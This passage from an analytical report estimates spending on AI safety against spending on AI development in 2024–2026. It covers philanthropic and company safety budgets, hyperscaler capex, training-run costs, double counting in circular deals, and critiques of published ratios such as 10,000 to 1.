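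OpenAI's work on cyberdefence raises a similar problem. In September 2026 the company promised $1 billion in subsidized access to its cybersecurity tools, with training and technical support, for water utilities, power grids, local governments and others, according to Reuters' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefense effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). An attack on a power grid is a severe risk, so this could belong in a broad count of safety spending. But the offer also introduces OpenAI's products to future customers. If the $1 billion is the normal price of that access, OpenAI will spend less than that to provide it.

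### Governments and universities

Several governments have set up institutes that test advanced AI models. The Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024) compared the funding announced for five of them by that September. The United States came last, behind Britain, the European Union, Canada and Singapore, with at most $10 million authorized for its AI Safety Institute. The center, an advocacy group, argued that this was especially low for a country that invests more in AI than any of the others.

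The totals in the comparison cover different lengths of time. The group itself called the American figure "middling at best" when measured per year. The EU hadn't said how long its initial budget would last, so the group assumed five years. If the real period was two and a half years, the EU's annual spending was twice the group's estimate.

Britain's early funding is just as hard to convert into a yearly amount. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million, about $125 million, for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became its AI safety institute. That is $25 million a year if spread over five years, or more than $60 million a year if spread over two. The British body is now called the AI Security Institute and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Sums announced in 2023 and 2024 are a poor guide to what either body spends in 2026, so any estimate of government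 spending this year is largely a guess.

University research is even harder to count. McAleese's estimate for universities ranged from $220,000 to $64 million a year, depending on whether he included only academics connected to effective altruism or others as well. His best guess was $1 million, not including the National Science Foundation's safety grants. He kept it low partly because he believed that most academic groups working on AI safety got their money from Coefficient Giving and similar funders, and the narrow count already includes that money.

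He also cites an estimate that universities contribute about as much to AI safety as the whole effective altruism movement. The reasoning is that universities do a great deal of research on related subjects, such as making AI systems more transparent or more robust (less likely to fail in unfamiliar situations). Even if only a small part of this research helps with severe risks, the universities' contribution is large.

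The disagreement is therefore about what share of related work to count as safety spending. The National Science Foundation spends roughly $1 billion a year on computer science. Counting 1% of that as relevant to severe risks adds $10 million, and counting 5% adds $50 million. In 2022 Britain's research funding agency announced £117 million (about $150 million) to train at least 500 doctoral students in AI. The programme's priorities included "responsible and trustworthy AI" alongside health, defence and agriculture. If a tenth of the students work on safety, that adds $15 million, spread over several years.

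Counting papers instead of money has the same problem. A paper on robustness might help people keep control of a very capable system, or it might help a car recognize a stop sign in the rain, and it may be impossible to tell which from the title. McAleese found over 200 researchers who listed AI safety as an interest on Google Scholar, but many worked for companies or nonprofits.

### The OpenAI Foundation

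The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business. At the end of 2025 it held about $167 billion in OpenAI, with $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That year it gave about $41 million, or 0.025% of its holding, to more than 200 organizations.

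Little or none of the $41 million seems to have gone to AI safety. Most of the grants probably came from a $50 million fund for community nonprofits that the foundation launched in 2025. Manifund puts the foundation's AI safety giving for that year at zero.

The OpenAI Foundation gave much more in 2026. By early December it had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese news report by TMTPost on the foundation's tax filing. But of the foundation's three main programmes (medical research, civil society and "AI resilience"), only the last is likely to include much safety work.

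OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) accounts for $50 million of the 2026 grants, which went to 163 nonprofits that run arts programmes, report local news or help people find housing. These nonprofits don't have to use AI. In June, the foundation was also finalizing more than $130 million in AI resilience grants. If both sums are part of the $1 billion, about $820 million is left, and some of that could also be for safety.

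The evidence supports a figure of about zero for safety grants paid in 2025 and only a guess for 2026. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board in September, which may lead to more safety funding.

Anthropic may become a similar source of money. It plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at its IPO price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Many employees also want to donate, but can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. None of this wealth has a fixed purpose, and charities working on global health and animal welfare also hope to receive some of it.

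### A low and a high total for 2026

The broad count for 2026 can only be a range, and several of its entries are assumptions. The table shows how much a strict count and a generous one could differ.

| Item | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow count, without the OpenAI Foundation | $1,300 million | $1,600 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Company safety staff | $190 million | $1,430 million |
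| Computing for safety work at companies | included above | $2,700 million |
| OpenAI's subsidized cyberdefence | $0 | $1,000 million |
| Government institutes | $35 million | $200 million |
| Other university research | $1 million | $64 million |
| **Total** | **about $1.5 billion** | **about $7.2 billion** |

The narrow count uses Manifund's expectations for 2026. The high figure uses them unchanged, and the low figure halves every entry except Coefficient Giving's.

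The low figure for company staff assumes that half of Glass.ai's 373 people work on severe risks, at $500,000 each, and doubles their pay, as McAleese did. The high figure assumes that the companies are right about the undercount and that a tenth of their 11,000 employees work on safety, at $1 million each plus 30% for taxes and benefits. The $2.7 billion for computing is 5% of the four companies' computing costs, assuming that together they spend three times as much as Anthropic. The 5% is the lower interpretation of OpenAI's old promise. It is a generous assumption because OpenAI reportedly didn't keep that promise.

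The government figures are the American and British amounts from 2023 and 2024, with the British money spread over five years, and a guess of $200 million that allows for growth and spending by other countries.

Companies account for about 86% of the difference between the two totals, and computing alone accounts for nearly half of it. Governments and universities add little to the difference, even though their figures are very uncertain. Philanthropy pays for about 85% of AI safety in the low total, while companies pay for about 70% in the high total. The high total could be larger if it included all the training that makes models follow instructions.

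## Company accounts: what counts as spending on AI development

Company accounts have no line for "AI development", so anyone comparing it with AI safety funding has to choose a substitute. The options range from about $400 million, the cost of training one model, to more than $700 billion, a year's spending on data centres and other equipment at four technology companies. The largest figure is closest to total spending on AI acceleration, while the smaller ones mainly cover work to make new models more capable.

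### Capital expenditure

After Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta reported their first-quarter results for 2026, the Financial Times added up their capex plans for the year and got about $725 billion, 77% more than the $410 billion of 2025. At the end of October, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put the total at $720–740 billion, almost unchanged. The four companies spent just over $210 billion in the third quarter, which Fitzgerald calculated was 84% of their spending in all of 2024. That implies about $250 billion for 2024, so their annual capex has nearly tripled in two years.

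| Company | Plan for 2026, in January | Plan for 2026, in October | Spent by the end of September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $175.7 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $132 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion | $106 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | $83.1 billion |
| **Total** | **over $640 billion** | **$720–740 billion** | **$496.7 billion** |

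The last column comes from a Turkish news report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. Fitzgerald's total for the same nine months is over $515 billion, probably because he includes finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases. Amazon may well exceed its plan, since it spent almost $79 billion in the third quarter and the plan leaves only $44 billion for the fourth.

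Some of this money has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's third-quarter capex, or 65%. (Fitzgerald gives the share as 73%, which doesn't match his own figures.) The rest went to Amazon's other businesses, including shops and deliveries. The cloud division also stores files and runs websites for customers who may not use AI.

Even AI chips are mostly used for work other than developing the most advanced models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's data centres were running the equivalent of about 16 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, at the end of 2025. Google put about half of its machine-learning computing into its cloud business, and in mid-2025 Meta used roughly half of its own to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Five leading developers (OpenAI, Google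 DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) together had the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s, or 38% of the total, according to the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

The five developers also use their chips to run existing models for customers. If half of their computing went to research and training, as it did at OpenAI in 2025, about a fifth of the world's AI computing went to developing frontier models. The fraction could be a quarter, because the world total may be nearer 12 million, depending on how long new chips sit idle before installation, which Epoch AI isn't sure about.

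The chips that serve customers arguably count as well, because they can switch to training and the income from customers helps pay for the next model. Serving more people also expands AI systems, so spending on it falls within AI acceleration spending. But because the total includes these chips, "$700 billion a year on making AI more powerful" is wrong if "more powerful" means more capable models.

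Capex also includes the full price of equipment in the year a company buys it, although the equipment lasts much longer. Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and 35% to data centres, which last between 7 and 40 years. If those shares apply to all of its $51.4 billion of capex that quarter, the purchases will add $6–8 billion a year to its depreciation, the part of an asset's price that accountants count as an expense each year.

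This distortion is large now because Alphabet's spending is growing so fast. If a company doubles its server purchases every year, the annual charge for all its servers is only about a third of what it pays for new ones. If Alphabet spent the same amount every year, the distortion would eventually disappear, because the charges for old and new equipment would add up to the yearly capex.

In other ways, the four companies' capex understates spending on AI development, because it leaves out researchers' salaries, electricity, and spending by all other companies and governments. Epoch AI expected worldwide AI capex to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026.

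Some data centres and chips also belong to companies that exist only to own them. Meta has a 20% share in projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will rent the buildings when they are ready. Fitzgerald doesn't know whether even Meta's 20% will appear in its capex. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* describes a similar deal, Big Sky, in which a separate company borrowed $35 billion to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic. A second similar deal is worth $63 billion. Adding up the capex of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would miss both of these deals.

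### Money raised and money promised

In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for $81.3 billion, the largest stock-market debut on record. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion* reports that Anthropic raised another $26 billion from business partners, bringing the deal to $107.3 billion. Part of the $81.3 billion goes to existing shareholders who sold shares, so Anthropic can't spend that part. SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, raised $85.7 billion in June, but it also builds rockets and satellites.

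The amount an AI company raises is a poor guide to what it spends. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, worked out from the company's prospectus that it had raised $141 billion before the share sale and still had $131 billion on hand. Anthropic has also spent tens of billions of dollars that it received from customers, so his conclusion that it has spent very little money is true only of investors' money. Counting investment rounds as spending would leave out the money from customers and include $131 billion that Anthropic had not spent.

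Commitments to future spending are larger still. Anthropic has agreed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, almost all for computing and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Much of this extends through 2045, and $70.7 billion, or 8%, is due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic may never pay some of the money it has provisionally agreed to spend. For example, its deal to rent Nvidia chips from SpaceXAI is worth up to $120.5 billion, but from early 2027 either company can cancel it with 90 days' notice.

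### Operating costs

Anthropic's operating costs were about $34.5 billion for the first nine months of 2026. In the first half of the year, the company had $16.3 billion of revenue and an operating loss of $693 million, so it spent $17.0 billion. In the third quarter it spent another $17.5 billion, which is its operating loss plus the $17.0 billion of revenue reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). A full year at the third-quarter rate would cost $70 billion.

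The same accounts also report a much larger figure, a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, but $94.3 billion of this is an accounting charge, not money Anthropic spent. Anthropic had issued notes that investors could exchange for shares. The notes rose in value as the company did, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss.

Operating costs include work that doesn't develop AI. In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent $3.2 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships, much of it fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude. Serving paying customers cost another $2.4 billion. Together these were a third of its costs. The rest includes research, but also lawyers, offices and safety staff, whose cost should count as safety spending.

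Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish more detail when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Epoch AI calculated from these documents that computing for research and development made up 45% of costs at MiniMax and 59% at Z.ai, while staff made up 15% and 23%. It also used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on research computing and $2.7 billion on serving customers. Anthropic's draft prospectus later showed $7.3 billion for all computing and infrastructure, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics confidential IPO filing reveals USD 80.7 billion H1 loss*. Epoch AI's two computing figures add up to $6.8 billion, about 7% less.

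### Computing for research and training

The cost of computing for research and training is a closer measure of the effort to make models more capable, though it leaves out researchers' pay. The best-known estimate is for OpenAI in 2024. Reporters saw investor documents showing $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving users and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it doubled the research figure to $2 billion. Adding training gives $5 billion for research and development, out of about $7 billion in total computing spending. Assuming three years would give $6 billion for research and development. The documents dated from September 2024, so the figures for part of the year were projections.

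| Company and period | All computing | Research and training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $7 billion | about $5 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $16 billion | about $9 billion (a projection) |
| OpenAI, 2026 | about $50 billion (planned) | no figure |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $7.3 billion | about $4.1 billion |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | at least $5.9 billion, including internal use |

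The latest breakdown of computing costs is in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion. Subtracting the $2.4 billion for paying customers and at most $640 million for free access to Claude leaves $5.9 billion. This remainder includes computing for safety research and for Claude's work for Anthropic's own staff, some of which may have been ordinary office tasks.

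OpenAI's research share fell from about 70% in 2024 to roughly half in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 52% in the first half of 2025 to 66% in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's higher share may not last. The company told investors that customers wanted more computing than it had available, which would have held down its spending on serving them.

Anthropic's spending has already risen sharply. Its second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, or $2.08 for each dollar it spent on computing, which implies that it spent about $5.6 billion on computing. In the third quarter it bought an additional $5 billion of computing. If this was on top of the second-quarter level, it spent over $10 billion on computing in those three months, more than in the first half of the year.

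A total for the industry requires guesswork. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 28% of the computing power used by the five leading developers. If it also accounts for 28% of their costs in 2026, its planned spending of $50 billion implies about $175 billion for all five. If half of that is for research and training, those would come to nearly $90 billion. The real figure could be well below this because Google and Meta own most of their chips and don't pay a cloud company's profit margin.

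### The cost of a training run

Headlines about a model's cost often refer to the final training run, which produces the version the company releases. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, Epoch AI estimated this cost by multiplying the number of chips (40,000–100,000 H100s) by the length of the run (90–165 days) and the hourly price of a chip ($1.50–3). The lowest values give $130 million and the highest give $1.2 billion. Values near the middle give about $390 million, close to the $400 million that Aigazine attributes to Epoch AI.

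When a developer doesn't reveal its chips or training time, researchers can start from the amount of arithmetic in the training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the developer achieves, and 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Suppose a model needs 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is within Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o. An H100's peak speed is about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At 25% utilization, the run takes about 22 million chip-hours and costs $45 million at $2 an hour. Halving the utilization would double the cost.

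Almost all spending on final training runs is for development, but counting only those runs leaves out most development spending. Denain and Wu found that final training runs made up 9.6% of research and development computing costs at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, unreleased models and generating training data. MiniMax's share may be higher because a company behind the leaders can copy what already works, but Z.ai is also behind and its share is close to OpenAI's. With only three companies and wide margins of error, it is hard to tell whether this explanation is right.

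The cost of a single training run is an unreliable measure of investment in AI, because it can fall while total development spending rises. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less computing for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, although the company's spending on computing for research and development grew from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion over the same period.

### Following one dollar

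Adding these measures together counts the same money more than once, as Anthropic's deals with Nvidia and Microsoft show. Mint's *Anthropic raised $81 billion in IPO despite $104 billion loss* reports that Nvidia is among the companies that agreed to invest $26 billion in Anthropic alongside its share sale. Anthropic has promised Microsoft at least $44.9 billion for computing on Nvidia chips between November 2026 and May 2033.

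Suppose one dollar goes all the way round, and 60 cents of each dollar Microsoft receives pays for chips:

1. Nvidia buys a dollar's worth of Anthropic shares. A tally of investment rounds shows $1.
2. Anthropic pays the dollar to Microsoft for computing. Its operating costs show $1.
3. Microsoft pays Nvidia 60 cents for chips. Its capex shows $0.60.

The three records add up to $2.60, but Anthropic has received only $1 of computing. Nvidia also has the 60 cents back and could invest it again. In reality, Microsoft buys the chips before renting them out, and Anthropic pays the rent over several years. A total for 2026 might therefore include the price of the chips, and the totals for 2027 to 2033 would include the rent for the same chips.

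SpaceXAI develops its own models and also rents chips to Anthropic, which will pay about $3.1 billion a month once it has the full capacity. Adding up what AI companies spend therefore counts the same chips twice, in SpaceXAI's capital expenditure and in Anthropic's operating costs.

The data centres are real, and suppliers' investments cover only part of what Anthropic has promised to pay them, though some critics of these "circular deals" conclude that the AI boom is partly an illusion. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and may add up to $15 billion, but even the full $33 billion is less than a third of the $110 billion that Anthropic must pay Amazon by 2036. The rest has to come from customers, lenders or other investors.

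A total for one year should therefore count each chip only once, either when its owner buys it or when an AI company rents it. Capex better measures how fast the industry is expanding, while AI companies' computing costs better measure what they currently spend on developing models. Money raised doesn't belong in either total.

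## Turning the figures into a ratio

Published ratios of development spending to safety spending range from about 100:1 to 10,000:1. Most of this spread comes from differences in what people counted. Readers can check a ratio when it appears with the two spending figures behind it, but many are quoted without them.

### Two ratios attributed to Stuart Russell

EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*, a web summary last updated in December 2025, attributes the 10,000 to 1 figure to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook. The summary gives no quotation, date or calculation for the figure.

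The other figures on the page don't support such a high ratio for safety spending as a whole. The page puts company spending at over $100 billion a year and total safety funding at $250–400 million, which gives about 250–400 to 1. To reach 10,000 to 1, the $100 billion has to be divided by $10 million, the page's figure for safety research in the public sector. Even that seems to cover only the American AI Safety Institute, because the same page lists about $160 million for government programmes. Using the $160 million gives 625 to 1. The famous ratio therefore seems to compare companies' AI spending with the budget of one small agency. (The page has other problems. It lists Open Philanthropy at about $10 million a year, less than a sixth of what McAleese found for 2024.)

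Russell may have intended a comparison that narrow. At a 2024 meeting of the UN's telecommunications agency, he called on companies to do more safety research because the resources of universities and governments were "a drop in the bucket", according to ITU's *AI Governance Day*. The 10,000 to 1 ratio is defensible as a rough comparison between companies and the American government, but people are wrong to repeat it as the ratio for all safety work.

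Tristan Harris doesn't give a date or inputs for the 2,000 to 1 ratio he credits to Russell either, according to The Singju Post's interview transcript (2026). The ratio is about right for 2024 if it compares the $250 billion of capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta with McAleese's $111 million, which gives 2,250 to 1. Both sums were out of date by the time of the interview in spring 2026.

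### Other published ratios

*Safety Spending at Scale*, a page on the same website as the 10,000 to 1 figure, puts the current ratio at 100 to 1. It describes $5–10 billion a year as five to ten times current safety spending, which implies that the field already gets about $1 billion a year. Both pages are consistent with $100 billion of development spending. The ratios differ by a factor of a hundred because the 10,000 to 1 figure uses $10 million for safety spending and the 100 to 1 figure uses $1 billion.

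The 100 to 1 ratio also appeared in 2017, in a forum answer to the question *Couldn't the money spent on AI safety research be better spent on AI research?* The "very loose guess" for safety spending that year was $10.5 million, so the ratio implies that AI research received only about $1 billion. If both estimates were correct, spending on each side would have grown about a hundredfold between the two dates.

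Globaia's *Faster Than Oversight*, an online collection of charts about AI, gives a range of 200–1,200 to 1 and attributes its width to two questions: whether all the big technology companies' capex counts as AI spending, and whether safety teams inside companies count as safety spending. A range is more useful than a single number here, though both ends can go out of date.

Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025), an investor's annual review of the field, says that 11 major American safety organizations would spend $133 million in 2025, less than the leading AI companies "burn in a day". That implies the companies burn more than $48 billion a year, at least 365 times as much.

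This is plausible if "burn" means total spending. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on computing in 2025 and had about 28% of the computing power used by the five leading developers. If it also accounted for 28% of their computing costs, the five spent $57 billion on computing, or $157 million a day. But "burn" often means the cash a company spends beyond its income, and that figure would be lower. The comparison also leaves out safety organizations in other countries and the companies' own safety teams.

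*Why does the US spend less than $0.1 billion/year on AI alignment/safety?*, a petition posted on the forum LessWrong, compares safety spending with the American military budget of about $800 billion. With $0.1 billion as the upper limit for safety, the ratio is at least 8,000 to 1. That limit is based partly on the AI Safety Institute's $10 million budget, which alone would give a ratio of 80,000 to 1. Adding the National Science Foundation's $10 million of safety grants for 2024 lowers the ratio to 40,000 to 1.

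Defence is in one way a better comparison for AI safety than data centres are, because safety and defence budgets both exist to protect people and neither has to earn a profit. The petition concludes from the ratio that anyone who wants to spend 8,000 times less on AI safety than on defence must be 99.999% sure that AI will cause no catastrophe. This conclusion assumes that spending should be proportional to risk. It also seems to assume that the chance of a military catastrophe is about 8%, because 8% divided by 8,000 is 0.001%.

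One commenter objected that risk alone isn't a good way to decide budgets. Someone replied that this was true, but that spending should still be "somewhat proportional" to risk. The objection seems right, because a budget should also depend on what the money can achieve. If $10 million removed most of a risk and the next billion did nothing about the rest, $10 million would be enough, however large the original risk.

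### The ratios for 2024, 2025 and 2026

A fair comparison uses sums from the same year. The table's wide measure of development spending is the capital expenditure of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Its narrow measure is what the five leading developers spend on computing for research and training, estimated by assuming that OpenAI accounts for 28% of that spending each year. The 28% share is from the end of 2025, so the estimate for 2024 is especially rough.

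For 2024, the narrow count of safety funding is the $230 million reached earlier from funders' own accounts, minus about $23 million of company and government money. For 2025, it is Manifund's total, with Manifund's figure of $409 million for Coefficient Giving replaced by Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million. For 2026, it is the middle of the earlier range of $1.3–1.6 billion.

The broad count for 2026 is $1.5–7.2 billion, from the earlier table. There are no comparable figures for 2024 and 2025, so the estimates for those years assume that companies' safety spending grew in line with the five developers' research computing. They hold government and university spending constant and exclude OpenAI's cyberdefence offer, which dates from 2026. For 2024, this method gives a low estimate of $38 million for company safety staff, close to McAleese's estimate of $32 million for 2023.

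| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex of four companies | $250 billion | $410 billion | $725 billion (planned) |
| Computing for research and training, five developers | $18 billion | $32 billion | $90 billion |
| Safety funding, narrow count | $0.21 billion | $0.51 billion | $1.45 billion |
| Safety funding, broad count | $0.3–1.3 billion | $0.6–2.2 billion | $1.5–7.2 billion |
| **Capex to narrow count** | **1,190 to 1** | **800 to 1** | **500 to 1** |
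| **Capex to broad count** | **190–830 to 1** | **190–680 to 1** | **100–480 to 1** |
| **Research computing to narrow count** | **86 to 1** | **63 to 1** | **62 to 1** |
| **Research computing to broad count** | **14–60 to 1** | **15–53 to 1** | **13–60 to 1** |

Using only 2026 figures, someone could therefore put the ratio anywhere from 13:1 to 500:1. The low end should be 12:1, because the generous count treats $2.7 billion of the companies' computing as safety spending, and that amount should be subtracted from their research computing.

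A simpler check, which needs no estimate of other donors' giving, compares four-company capex with Coefficient Giving's commitments alone. Capex was about 1,490 times those commitments in 2024 and 1,170 times in 2025. It is at most 725 times in 2026, because Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion. This ratio falls at roughly the same rate as the ratio for the narrow count.

Between 2024 and 2026, the four companies' capex almost tripled and the narrow count of safety funding rose about sevenfold, so the ratio of capex to safety funding more than halved. But the difference in dollars grew from $250 billion to about $724 billion. The companies added about $380 of capex for each extra dollar of safety funding. Globaia's statement that the gap "is not closing" is therefore correct only if the gap is measured in dollars.

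The ratio fell less against research computing, from 86 to 1 in 2024 to 63 to 1 in 2025. It then hardly changed, because the developers' research budgets grew almost as fast as safety grants. The broad count shows no clear trend against research computing, partly because the estimates for earlier years assume that companies' safety spending follows their computing.

Multi-year grants also inflate the 2026 figure for safety funding. If a third of that year's commitments pay for work in 2027 and 2028, the narrow count drops to about $970 million and the capex ratio rises from 500 to 1 to 750 to 1. The same correction would raise the 2025 ratio, probably by less, since the biggest grants came in 2026.

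Mixing years changes the ratio far more than any of these adjustments. Dividing the planned capex for 2026 by McAleese's $111 million for 2024 gives about 6,500 to 1, thirteen times the same-year ratio. The mistake is easy to make because new capex figures come out every quarter, while the $100 million figure has been in circulation for years.

### Problems that better figures can't fix

Companies build data centres because they expect to get their money back. If a company buys $100 million of chips and earns $120 million by renting them out, after paying all its other costs, it ends up $20 million richer. A foundation that gives $100 million to researchers ends up $100 million poorer. Its spending is therefore evidence of how much it is willing to give up for safety, whereas the company's reflects how profitable it expects AI to be.

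This is a serious problem for the argument that society has its priorities wrong. An investor can put money into chips without caring whether AI advances, and could sell them if another investment offered a better return. Some of the investment may also fail. In Hindustan Times' *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble*, Russell says the industry is "nowhere close" to earning a substantial return on investments of $3 trillion. If he is right, investors will lose a great deal of money, but they invested it expecting a profit.

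Gifts to other causes are a better comparison for judging donors' priorities. For companies, the closest equivalent to a grant is safety work that doesn't help them sell anything, such as the $10 million of the training budget in the earlier example. No published accounts show how much companies spend on such work.

A ratio in dollars also exaggerates the difference in staff, because capex pays for chips and buildings while much of the philanthropic money pays for people. At $2 an hour, $10 million rents about 570 H100 chips for a year. The same sum employs 25 researchers for a year if each costs $400,000.

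Headcounts give much lower ratios than dollars do. EA Crux Project estimates that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, compared with 30,000 to 100,000 on making AI more capable. That is between 27 and 91 to 1, although the larger number is a guess and the smaller one leaves out many safety researchers inside companies. Glass.ai counted about 28 other employees for each person doing safety-related work at four leading developers. Headcount isn't necessarily a better measure than dollars, because a team can have enough people and still be short of chips.

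The value of a dollar also changes at different speeds depending on what it buys. Air Street Press reports that the capability available per dollar was doubling every 3.4 months at Google and every 5.8 months at OpenAI. At the slower rate, a dollar buys about four times as much capability after a year. A dollar spent on a researcher's salary doesn't gain value this way unless the researcher uses AI to do more work. Even if the ratio stays constant, the difference in what each side can do with its money could therefore grow.

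The ratio can change greatly depending on how a company is classified. Anthropic, for example, argues that safety research requires advanced models. If all of its costs counted as safety spending on that basis, adding its $34.5 billion of operating costs for the first nine months of 2026 to the narrow count would raise safety funding from $1.45 billion to about $36 billion and cut the capex ratio from 500:1 to 20:1.

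Few people would accept that calculation, but we can't use Anthropic's accounts to settle how to split its costs. People who agree on every figure could still disagree about which side of the ratio each one belongs on.

### Does a large ratio mean too little safety work?

Even at a ratio of 500 to 1, there could be enough safety work, because making something safe can cost much less than building it. Suppose a bridge costs $500 million and the engineers' calculations and tests cost $5 million. The bridge may be safe even though the ratio of construction to safety analysis is 100 to 1. The 2017 forum answer describes it as "weird" for only 1% of the effort in a project to go into making sure it does what it should, but 1% could be enough for this bridge.

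The same answer quotes someone who points out that civil engineers just talk about building bridges, not about "building bridges that don't fall down", and who thinks AI developers should see their work the same way. If they did, safety would be part of every project and a company might have no separate safety budget. Dividing its development spending by its safety spending would then give an infinite ratio, even if the company took safety very seriously.

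Research can also be cheap because many people can use the same result. If a $20 million project finds a reliable way to stop models deceiving their users, every developer can apply it. A company that doubles its capex by building a second data centre to run the same model for more customers doesn't need to discover the method again. The model is no harder to control, although more customers may mean more misuse. Harris illustrates his 2,000 to 1 ratio with a car that accelerates 2,000 times as much but has no steering. In a real car, the steering costs much less than the engine, so a large difference in cost doesn't indicate that the car is unsafe.

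An important weakness of the comparison with bridges is that engineers already know how to keep a bridge standing, so they mostly pay to apply that knowledge. Russell says that nobody knows how to control systems more intelligent than people. If he is right, AI developers also have to pay to discover how, which could cost $20 million or $200 billion and has no fixed relation to the price of a data centre.

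Russell also rejects the idea of a trade-off between safety and progress. He argues that the Chernobyl disaster, not regulation, ended the growth of nuclear power, and that "without safety you don't get the benefits". This gives AI companies a commercial reason to pay for safety, but they may still pay too little, because one company's accident could harm all its competitors, and each may hope that the others will do the expensive work.

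A stronger reason to think AI safety needs more than the small share of a bridge budget is that much of the research now requires advanced models and large amounts of computing. A researcher who wants to know whether a capable model hides its intentions can't necessarily learn this from a weak one, and may have to repeat the experiment when a new model comes out. In the discussion of the LessWrong petition, one commenter thought the field could easily spend a billion dollars just on better tests of models and on interpretability, the study of how models work inside. Coefficient Giving is encouraging the organizations it funds to plan for more computing and higher salaries.

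*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which an AI company splits a growing supply of computing power among making models more capable, doing safety research and serving customers. A regulator tries to minimize the chance of catastrophe while limiting both the services customers lose and the delay to new capabilities.

Extra computing for safety can come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. If it comes from capability research, safety researchers get more time before each advance, but the company also stays at each dangerous level for longer and customers wait longer for the benefits. Which source involves the smaller sacrifice depends on how much customers will gain when the dangerous period ends. If they will gain a lot, they would also lose a lot from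 a delay, so they should give up the computing now.

When Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, moving computing from customers to safety research early on reduces the chance to 51%. When he assumes 25%, it falls to 14%. These numbers come from a model, so they aren't evidence of how dangerous AI is. They also depend on how quickly safety research turns computing into useful knowledge, which nobody has measured well.

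The model nevertheless explains why spending on safety might have to grow with spending on AI. It also reveals another weakness of the ratio. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power and uses 50 for capability research, 2 for safety and 48 for customers. Its ratio of capability research to safety is 25 to 1. Moving 6 units from customers to safety lowers the ratio to about 6 to 1, while moving them from capability research lowers it to 5.5 to 1. The resulting ratios are similar, but only taking units from capability research slows the development of more capable AI.

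One can argue for more safety spending without using the ratio. The economist Charles Jones asks how much it would be worth paying to reduce the risk, and concludes that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). If AI companies halved their spending on data centres, every capex ratio in the table would fall by half, but his argument would still hold.

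## Lobbying disclosures: what companies and safety groups report

Claims that industry outspends AI safety advocates in Washington are mostly based on federal lobbying reports. Each report gives a single total for everything an organization lobbied on during a quarter, so it doesn't show how much a technology company spent on AI policy.

The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, audits these reports every year and explains the rules in *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026). A lobbyist is someone who contacts officials more than once for a paying client and, over three months, spends at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying. A lobbying firm must register a client if it expects to earn more than $3,500 from that client in a quarter. An organization with its own lobbyists must register if it expects to spend more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter.

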